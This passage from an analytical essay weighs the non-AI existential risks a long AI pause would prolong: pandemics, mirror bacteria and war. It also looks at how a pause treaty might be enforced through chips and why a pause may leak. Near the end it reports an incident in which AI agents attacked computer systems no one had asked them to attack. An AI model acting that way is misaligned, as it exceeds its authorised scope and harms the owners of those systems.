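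Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard begins at 0.0001% per year, about the superforecasters' average for extinction from engineered pathogens, and doubles every five years. A ten-year pause would then carry a total risk of about 0.002%, roughly twice what a constant hazard would give. A fifty-year pause would carry about 0.7%, roughly 150 times the constant figure. If the hazard grows in anything like this way, the later years of a long pause are much riskier than the first ones.

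But the hazard need not grow, because *s* can fall while N rises. Better vaccines, faster detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air and stricter screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA would reduce *s*. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that advances in defence could cut the risk by many orders of magnitude. Several tournament forecasters expected attacking to get easier faster than defending. Others doubted that states would want weapons they could not direct at a particular target.

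In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They said this would rise to 1.5% once AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. A pause on more capable systems would leave models like o3 in use. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the yearly risk from lone attackers at 0.15%, which might rise to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills.

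These are probabilities of an epidemic, and nearly all epidemics of that size would leave almost everyone alive. If one in 10,000 ended humanity, a rate of 1.5% per year would mean an extinction risk of 0.00015% per year, close to the superforecasters' figure. Ord's 0.034% would require about one in 44 to end humanity. Most of the disagreement about engineered pandemics is therefore about the share of such epidemics that would end humanity, on which there is hardly any evidence.

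### Mirror bacteria

In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, a danger not named in any of the earlier surveys. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary of the biologists' argument, such an organism would probably resist natural predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

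If the biologists are right, the usual reason for thinking that a disease could not kill everyone becomes weaker. Isolated communities might avoid a human virus by turning strangers away, but a bacterium that lived in soil and infected crops could reach them without a human carrier. It could also threaten the survivors' food supply. We can't infer from this how probable the outcome is, and the biologists' warning concerned an organism that nobody had made.

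The case can support either side of the argument over a pause. Ord seems to have been right to leave a large allowance for unforeseen risks, since one turned up within five years of his book. But the scientists best placed to do the work saw the danger early and asked everyone to stop. As long as nobody builds a mirror bacterium, the yearly risk from one is zero, however long the pause lasts. That would change if the methods became easy enough for a small group to use.

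### Climate change and unforeseen risks

Climate change adds little to the extinction risk of a ten-year pause. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that its direct extinction risk is very low. Kemp and colleagues replied in 2022 that researchers had left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, carbon dioxide at about three times today's level breaks up low clouds and adds another 8°C of warming. The modellers stress how uncertain this is, and reaching that level would take far longer than a decade. The worst cases would deserve more attention if the pause lasted a century.

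Ord's allowances for unforeseen and other human-made risks are a bigger problem. Together they come to more than 5% per century, about three fifths of his non-AI total, and there is almost nothing to check them against. The superforecasters may have made a similar allowance. Their median forecasts for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians don't have to add up, so the gap could be an artefact. If it was a real allowance for unnamed dangers, it would come to about 0.007% per year, several times their figure for nuclear war and engineered pandemics combined.

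### The estimates compared

The table gives each probability over the period the forecasters considered, with the constant yearly equivalent in brackets. All the survey figures are medians.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.1% (0.001%) | 3.3% (0.034%) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 4% (0.05%) | 0.8% (0.01%) |
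| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% (0.0009%) | 0.01% (0.0001%) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (13 nuclear, 7 biology) | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 8% (0.11%) | 3% (0.04%) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (13 nuclear, 7 biology) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% (0.007%) | 1% (0.013%) |
| Williams and colleagues, 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% (0.25%) | not asked |
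| Williams and colleagues, 41 superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 1% (0.05%) | not asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | not asked | (0.3%) |

Adding the two columns gives a yearly extinction risk of about 0.001% on the superforecasters' figures, 0.02% on the experts' and 0.035% on Ord's. Over a ten-year pause, those come to about 1 in 9,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 290. The superforecasters' total is the lowest, but it is still about twenty times their own estimate of extinction from non-human causes other than disease, so the natural rate greatly understates the risk of waiting even on the most optimistic figures.

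Ord and the superforecasters give similar estimates of the risk from nuclear war, but their estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than 200. Ord's wider definition of the outcome probably explains only some of that gap. He applies the same definition to nuclear war, which seems at least as likely to cause a permanent collapse.

The results also depend on who took part in the tournament, which had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote the full report, which says that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement with an unusual interest in extinction. About half of the experts dropped out before the end. People who already worried about extinction were probably more willing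 to spend months discussing it.

The question's format can matter even more. Members of the public asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than those asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would sway experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but nobody had tested it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments. The forecasters' track records do not settle who is right either. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions with known answers and found the two groups about equally accurate. People who did well on those questions were no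 more likely to hold any particular view about risks in 2100.

The newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), is better suited to thinking about a pause because it asked about both slow and rapid AI progress. Assuming rapid progress, experts gave a 15% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves roughly 5% for everything else. Assuming slow progress, they put the AI figure at 2% and attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI, which again leaves roughly 5%. The subtraction is crude, but it puts the risk from other disasters, most of which would leave most people alive, at about 0.07% per year whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

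### Disasters that could end a pause

A catastrophe that leaves most people alive is much more likely than extinction, and it could still raise the risk of extinction indirectly. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world too damaged by nuclear war to divert an asteroid. With AI, the more immediate worry is that a war would destroy the agreement to pause. Rival powers that have promised not to build superintelligence need ways to check on each other, such as inspecting data centres or tracking advanced chips. Governments at war are unlikely to let the enemy's inspectors in, and each would have a strong motive to build the most powerful AI it could before the other did.

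New START shows that such arrangements are fragile even without a war between the parties. It gave the United States and Russia verification, transparency and numerical limits, which a negotiated AI pause would also require, but it lapsed after fifteen years.

A conflict over Taiwan would be especially damaging because it would set the United States against China, the two countries whose cooperation a pause most needs. The experts' 25% chance of an invasion by 2030 is about 5% per year. If half of such invasions ended a pause, and the rush to build AI afterwards made the eventual launch one percentage point more dangerous than an orderly one, each year of waiting would indirectly add about 0.025 percentage points of risk. That is more than twenty times the direct extinction risk on the superforecasters' figures. Only the 5% comes from a survey. The other two inputs are assumptions, and the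 estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

Only the part of this danger that comes from waiting should count against the pause. An invasion of Taiwan might happen anyway, and a war during an open AI race could be worse than a war during a pause, because the systems would be closer to completion and the companies already in a hurry. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so an invasion could slow AI development everywhere for years.

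Pandemics happen more often than great-power wars. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a natural pandemic killing more than a million people within ten years at 22%, with individual forecasts from 10% to 30%. A natural outbreak would probably distract governments more than it set them against each other. An outbreak that one power blamed on another's laboratory would do more harm to an agreement built on trust, whether or not the accusation was true. Such a dispute would probably not be settled quickly, since the origin of Covid is still contested.

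Danger sometimes leads rivals to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and within weeks signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But this cooperation followed a crisis that ended without war. After the atomic bombings of 1945, the same two governments discussed putting atomic energy under international control but failed to agree, and by 1949 both had tested nuclear weapons.

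## AI development that a pause does not stop

An agreement to pause AI could last for decades without stopping everyone. Some governments, companies or groups might keep developing advanced AI, openly or in secret. If there is some chance each year that one of these unpaused actors builds a superintelligence, AI becomes a state risk as well as a transition risk, because the total risk grows the longer the pause lasts.

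A pause can also make the eventual launch of advanced AI more dangerous, by letting less careful developers take the lead or by replacing gradual progress with a sudden jump. Either problem can result from states that don't join the pause, secret projects, or better algorithms and hardware.

### States outside the agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up to the present frontier in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably get there in a couple of years. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, and nobody knows how much longer.

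The six-month estimate dates from 2025, but the gap is still short. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. Such comparisons cover only released models, so the real American lead may be larger.

Followers might not catch up with the leader at the same speed during a pause. They can read the leader's papers and train their models on its outputs, and both would become scarcer if the leader stopped. But those outside the pause would also see a chance to overtake, and Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expects their governments to promote AI harder for that reason. She also expects the least safety-conscious researchers to join companies based in those countries, often working remotely.

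### Secret projects

A government could sign an agreement to pause and keep developing AI in secret, or a company in a paused country could rent computers abroad. For now, such a project would be hard to hide, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but warned that this might change as governments realised how superintelligence would affect the balance of power.

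A superintelligence built in secret would probably be more dangerous than one built openly, because outside experts could not check the work and the staff would rush to finish before anyone found them.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) cites a halving every nine months for computer vision, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

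Most pause proposals limit how much computing a developer may use for training. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after five years a developer who stays within the limit can train a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing when the limit was set. Regulators would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to keep capabilities from rising. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to around two years of progress at that rate.

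A cap on large training runs would not stop algorithms from improving, because much of the research on them uses small experiments. The threefold estimate may be too low for 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If a pause left those systems in use, they could keep looking for better algorithms.

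### Better hardware and the compute overhang

Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capability afterwards. Belrose points out that most pause proposals restrict training but not chip development, because chips have too many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year pause, and developers could use the full increase as soon as the pause ended. Existing models would also improve during the pause, since better chips let them try more ideas and check more of their own work.

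She thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models from one generation to help align the next, and a jump takes that opportunity away. Governments could lift a pause in stages, but she doubts they would manage it neatly, and hardware would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause.

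The overhang may be smaller than her figures suggest. A long ban on frontier training would remove one of the main reasons to buy the most advanced chips, so manufacturers would probably invest less in them. Companies would still want chips to run existing models, though.

The table combines the hardware trend with three assumptions about algorithms, for a training run that costs $100 million when the pause begins.

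| Algorithmic progress during the pause | Cost of an equally capable model after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold every year | $100,000 | $100 |
| Threefold every two years | $1.6 million | $26,000 |
| None | $25 million | $6 million |

The table shows why a long pause that does not restrict research on algorithms would probably fail. Over ten years at these rates, better hardware cuts the cost by a factor of 16, and better algorithms cut it by a factor of 59,000. The $100 figure is not a forecast, because almost no trend that steep lasts ten years, least of all when nobody may run large experiments.

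### Four kinds of pause

| Who stops, and how | States outside | Secret projects | Better algorithms | Better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops | Continue, as do rivals at home | Nobody checks | Continue | Continues |
| One country stops | Continue | Police can search at home, but not abroad | Continue | Continues |
| Leading states cap training by treaty | Smaller states continue | Harder to hide if inspectors have access | Continue | Continues |
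| The treaty also limits chips and research | Continue with few advanced chips | Much harder to hide | Slow down | Continues, but inspectors know where most of the chips are |

One company or country can still stop safely while its lead lasts. A developer two years ahead can spend almost two years on safety work and still launch first. Some people call this a surgical pause. It works best just before AI becomes dangerous, when the models are most useful to study. But the leader would have to recognise that moment and know how far behind its rivals were, and a lead of six months would leave little room for error about either.

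Hardware is the part of AI development that the strictest treaty restricts least. Monitored chips still work, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start training AI models on them the same day.

### The 2023 debate

In a September 2023 debate on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Belrose argued against pausing AI. She thought a truly global pause was very unlikely, because each country could gain so much by refusing to join or by cheating, and that a partial pause would push development towards less careful people. She also thought a global pause would be harmful even if governments achieved it, because the power needed to enforce it might lead to permanent worldwide tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe.

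In the discussion she put the chance of tyranny, if enforcement worked, at roughly 30–40%, and the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. Anyone who accepts both figures should reject an enforced pause, whatever they think about overhangs. Even someone who puts the AI risk at 20% should probably reject it if the tyranny figure is right. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the tyranny figure, which was only a rough guess.

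Matthew Barnett worried more that a pause would last too long. He gave a 10–50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Germany's suspension of some nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause could also become permanent if governments required developers to prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. The growing overhang would give governments another reason to delay ending the pause.

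He did not think such a ban would hold without extreme measures. Governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, and a country that developed advanced AI alone would gain far more than a tax haven does. If chips were made eleven times as expensive, ordinary hardware progress would bring the cost back down in only about a decade. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think anyone had shown that such a catastrophe was imminent.

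David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, agreed with Belrose about unilateral halts, which he said favour "the least responsible actors". He wanted a moratorium negotiated among many countries, with a body that could approve systems as evidence of their safety accumulated. Commenting on Belrose's essay, he complained that she had attacked a temporary pause by a few countries, which he was not proposing. She replied that a national pause would not lead to a global one just because it was called a stopgap.

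Events have fit Belrose's view better than Manheim's on this point. Manheim called on every country to ban by law, from 2025, any model larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, unless an international regulator had reviewed it. No such regulator exists, and developers have gone far beyond GPT-4.

They also disagreed about whether past bans on technology have worked. One commenter offered to bet $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, though he admitted neither was quite what the commenter had in mind. His better argument was that treaties rarely fail completely. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop every country that wanted the bomb, but without it far more countries would probably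 have one. He could think of hardly any treaties that had made things worse.

### How a treaty might be enforced

Manheim conceded in 2023 that there was no reasonable way yet to monitor a pause, much less enforce one. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards a halt as the best way to avoid extinction, have since published a detailed plan for doing both. They drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models under the treaty.

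Inspectors would enforce these limits mainly through the chips:

1. Governments find the existing chips with company records, mandatory reports, intelligence work, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors can also demand to see a suspicious site.
2. They track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them.
3. Owners move any group of more than 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, into a monitored building. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
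4. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.

The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against states that stayed outside the treaty, and could go as far as directly disrupting a project.

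Inspectors would not have to find every chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes their task as confirming that undeclared sites have few advanced chips and that few chips at declared sites lack the required features. This tolerance is realistic while frontier training needs thousands of chips and algorithms improve slowly. If each H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, sixteen of them would need four years to reach the 10^24-operation limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about five months. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips, although democracies would find the restrictions on research hardest to accept.

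Scher and colleagues acknowledge that political will for the treaty does not exist, that a member state might run a secret AI project, and that a country with a large stock of chips could quickly break out of the treaty. They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but might not be if they adopted it later. The draft mostly controls training. They say that if someone had already trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also need more invasive measures to control how people use existing models.

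According to Amodei, AI systems now drive much of the progress in AI. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore probably have to be much more intrusive than the 2025 draft, and so harder to negotiate.

Countries might also slow AI without a treaty by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as high under such threats and low under an agreed halt. The low rating is plausible if nearly every state joins willingly. If a nuclear-armed state refused, the coalition's last resort would resemble sabotage and could lead to the kind of catastrophe that a pause is partly meant to avoid.

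### Talks about slowing down in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools governments would need to slow AI development. According to the statement, the world does not yet have these tools. In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

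None of this amounts to a pause. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but he does not propose to halt training. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that he ranks possible agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a real pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that progress would remain rapid. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, called the cooperation that a slowdown would need "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

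The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have at least begun to talk, agreeing in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official statements mention exchanges of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

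These steps do not limit anyone's training or let inspectors into a data centre. An incident channel could still be a useful start. Arms control has often begun with small confidence-building measures, and MIRI proposes to reach its own treaty in stages for that reason. But a pause that began in the next year or two would more likely resemble one of the first two designs in the table than the last.

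### Whether a leaky pause still helps

A pause can slow AI development everywhere even if it doesn't stop all of it. Belrose herself assumes that AI in countries outside a pause would improve at a "somewhat reduced pace". A commenter under Manheim's essay argues that rogue states make few chips and are far from the frontier, that export controls have delayed nuclear programmes for decades, and that states would feel less need to race if the leading AI developers had stopped.

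A secret project that evades a pause could still take years to match the best models that existed when the pause began. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the project has one hundredth of the computing power that the leading developers used for those models. If algorithms improve threefold every year, the project will match the models in a little over four years. If the pause halves the rate of improvement, it will take more than eight. Better chips would shorten both times, and a lack of experienced staff would lengthen them.

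A pause that doesn't stop all AI development could work well for a few years but fail badly over fifty. This leakage is therefore a weak objection to a short pause among the leading states, but a strong one to the decades-long halt that MIRI wants, unless governments can restrict research on algorithms. It is also a strong objection to a long unilateral halt, because rivals a few months behind can catch up without a secret project.

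Some of this can be measured. If Chinese progress slowed when American companies published less or released models later, that would suggest that followers depend on the leaders and that even a partial pause would slow the followers. Researchers could test how many algorithmic improvements they still find when limited to small experiments. The United States and China could each try to locate all the advanced chips on its own territory and see how many it missed.

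The hardest thing to measure is how much less careful the developers who did not pause would be. If they were as careful as those who stopped, a pause that gave them the lead would still delay superintelligence without making it more dangerous. The current leaders' record is not especially reassuring. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and says that similar but less serious incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

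## Whether advanced AI would reduce the other risks

Suppose an aligned superintelligence did nothing to prevent nuclear war. The yearly risk of nuclear war would then be the same after the launch as before it, and postponing the launch would add no nuclear risk. A pause prolongs only the avoidable hazard, which is the part of the yearly risk that launching aligned AI would remove:

avoidable hazard = yearly risk before launch − yearly risk after a successful launch

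The first term, the annual risk from everything except AI, is about 0.09% on Ord's estimates. Any figure for the second term, the same risk once advanced AI exists, is a guess because nobody has built a superintelligence. If AI halved the risk from engineered pandemics and changed nothing else, the avoidable hazard would be about 0.017% per year, less than a fifth of the total. If AI made the other risks worse, the avoidable hazard would be negative, and a pause would protect people from those risks as well as from AI.

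### The order of arrival

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) compares two orders in which humanity might develop superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology. He feared that people would use nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it without superintelligence's help and then survive superintelligence too. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help them deal with nanotechnology. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His book *Superintelligence* repeats the argument and adds that nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer.

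Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if people build it now, and *s′* the chance if they build it later. Let *n* be the chance that the other technology does so if people face it alone, and *r* the fraction of that risk that would remain if they had an aligned superintelligence to help. The chances of surviving both are

AI first: (1 − s)(1 − rn)

AI second: (1 − s′)(1 − n)

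If waiting leaves the AI risk unchanged, building AI first is better whenever it would reduce the other risks at all (*r* less than 1). But a pause is meant to make the AI risk after waiting (*s′*) smaller than the risk now (*s*). Suppose *s* is 20%, the other risk during the pause (*n*) is 5%, and an aligned superintelligence would remove that other risk completely. Waiting is then safer if it brings the AI risk below about 15.8%. If superintelligence would remove only half of the other risk, waiting is safer if it brings the AI risk below about 17.9%.

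Bostrom also assumed that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later. If a permanent ban prevented this, humanity would never face *s′*. He expected the first superintelligence to speed up every field and to develop nanotechnology itself, so building AI first would bring the other technologies sooner, but with a superintelligence to help manage them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, criticises the common assumption that aligned AI would solve every other problem. According to the paper, AI that can replace human researchers would bring very rapid technological change, which would create many challenges besides alignment.

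Bostrom did not always think the argument called for haste. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, reports that he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk from AI. It also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the idea that because astronomers have found no civilisation spreading visibly through space, something stops nearly all planets from producing one. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is probably not hostile AI, because a hostile AI would probably spread visibly through space too. The other dangers might then be worse than Bostrom thought. But the obstacle could just as well lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, so this is weak evidence about the next few decades. By 2026 Bostrom was writing that the risk from sources other than AI "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies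 appear.

The order-of-arrival argument applies a general principle from the 2014 book, differential technological development. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, people should slow technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. The principle could support pausing AI as easily as rushing it. A government worried about engineered pathogens could slow the most dangerous biology, as biologists have tried to do with mirror bacteria, instead of speeding up AI. If both technologies slowed together, a pause would not change which came first.

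### Alexander's forecast

After the 2023 debate on the EA Forum, the writer Scott Alexander gave a forecast that makes a long pause look dangerous. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humanity would be dead or in severe decline within a hundred years. He thought synthetic biology was the most likely cause of extinction. His possible causes of decline included economic stagnation, totalitarianism and falling birth rates.

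Alexander's 50% is far above the 9% per century that Ord's estimates imply, but it includes outcomes less severe than extinction. Some of these, such as a severe decline from which society recovers, would not be existential catastrophes. Alexander did not say how much of the 50% was for each outcome. If a fifth of it was for extinction or permanent ruin, he and Ord would roughly agree.

The 50% estimate also covers a century without AI, which is much longer than most proposed pauses. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be 6.7% over ten years. It would be lower if the danger comes late, as Alexander expected, since he thought most of these problems would take a few generations to reach a crisis. He also doubted that even drastic restrictions could delay AI by more than about thirty years. He concluded that short, well-designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding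 much risk of social collapse. The forecast is a serious argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a pause of a few years.

AI would not necessarily prevent the decline he feared, either. It might well cure economic stagnation but could make totalitarianism worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how AI surveillance already gives governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them.

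### Three ways AI could help

Bostrom's 2026 paper suggests that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, advise leaders on the likely effects of major decisions, and help countries avoid war. In his 2003 paper, he goes further and imagines one that could take weapons away from people. Some of these would require much more capable AI than others.

**Better defences**, such as vaccines, treatments and faster detection of outbreaks, need the least capable AI. Existing systems already help with the underlying science. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. But other steps often take longer than design. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't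 authorise it until that December. Better AI might shorten the trials and improve the factories, but people would still have to build the factories and agree to take the vaccine. Medical defences also would not prevent a nuclear war.

**Better decisions and diplomacy** could reduce a wide range of risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They would need AI that gives clearly better advice than the best human advisers and that rival governments both trust. But governments often know what would help and don't do it. The nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 doubted that leaders would adopt even simple safety measures. A superintelligence might find terms that both sides preferred, or a way to verify a promise without exposing military secrets, but the side that did not build it would have good reason to distrust it.

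**Control over who can build dangerous things** needs the most capable AI. The AI would have to be able to detect and stop any project in the world that could end civilisation. Bostrom thought in 2003 that a superintelligence could probably develop weapons capable of "safely disarming a nuclear power". Of the three, only control could plausibly bring the total risk close to zero, which would make the avoidable hazard nearly as large as the full 0.09%. It also requires people to hand over the most power. If the AI or its owners abused that power, they could create the permanent tyranny that Belrose feared from an enforced pause.

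Someone who expects aligned AI to reduce risk mainly through better medicine should use a much lower estimate of the avoidable hazard than someone who expects it to police the world.

### Whether biology gets more dangerous first

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) accepts that an aligned superintelligence could end the danger from engineered pathogens, but argues that this is no reason to hurry. The argument runs as follows:

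1. Nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone.
2. AI speeds up biology in general, and people cannot advance the whole field while staying ignorant of exactly the parts that such a pathogen would require.
3. So the dangerous knowledge arrives sooner, even if every AI refuses to help make weapons.
4. AI removes the danger only once it can stop everyone from using that knowledge, which means controlling society.

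If human scientists would have needed a century to reach this knowledge, and AI makes a century of progress in a decade, the danger arrives by 2036, and governments have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred. Step 2 fits what AI companies say they want. OpenAI introduced a test of AI on routine laboratory work in November 2026, and says in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that it wants to help scientists accelerate biological research, from understanding disease to developing treatments.

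The argument is convincing about the risk in any given year in the near future. But the post concedes that the risk in 2036 with AI might be no higher than the risk in 2126 without it, and the decision about whether to hurry depends more on the total risk over the whole dangerous period than on the level in 2036. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI the knowledge becomes available late this century and adds 0.1% risk per year for fifty years, until defences catch up. The total is 4.9%. With AI, the knowledge becomes available in 2036 and adds 0.5% per year, but only until AI is good enough to protect people. The total is then 2.5% if that takes five years and 9.5% if it takes twenty.

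So a fast transition could reduce biological risk overall. According to the post, however, humanity is also most likely to lose control of AI in a fast transition, because there would be little time to solve alignment or decide what a superintelligence should do. Many people who think an AI takeover is unlikely expect slow progress, so they should also expect a long period in which AI has increased biological risk but can't yet protect people from it.

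The post sets aside the balance between attack and defence because the ability to make an extinction-level pathogen would rise from zero to above zero whatever the balance. But the balance still matters, since good defences could keep the risk very small. One commenter on the post doubts that the ability is zero even now, and guesses that some states have had it for decades but have had no reason to use it. If so, AI's main effect would be to give the ability to smaller groups, some of which might want to use it.

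Another commenter objects that, in this argument, AI speeds up biology but not the institutions that manage it. The commenter's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. If defenders get such a model slightly before attackers do, they can fix the flaws first. A third commenter thinks defence has a natural advantage in software that it may not have in biology. A short head start is worth less in biology because nobody can patch the human immune system the way a company can patch millions of computers overnight, and because mirror bacteria would threaten crops and wild ecosystems as well as people.

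Step 4 is the weakest. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for eighty years without controlling all of physics, because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce. Companies that sell synthetic DNA are a similar bottleneck for biology, though a less effective one. Transformer reported that, as of February 2026, no American law required them to check their orders for dangerous sequences. One commenter suggests steering AI towards narrow uses, such as watching for signs of new pathogens, and limiting what else governments could do with it. The commenter agrees that complete control may be the only permanent solution, but thinks narrower measures could delay the need for it for a long time. That seems right for the next few decades. If making such a pathogen ever became very easy, these bottlenecks would fail, and the post's choice between constant danger and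 constant control would be hard to escape.

### Aligned AI and dangerous capabilities

The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks superintelligence would be dangerous even if its developers solved alignment. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis is that such technologies exist. If it is true, a system that understands nature far better than people do will find some of them, because the knowledge needed to cure diseases is so close to the knowledge needed to cause them.

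An aligned AI might refuse to share what it found. Nielsen doubts that this would protect people for long:

- Armed forces, open-source groups and others will want models without such limits, and can use the same training techniques to build them.
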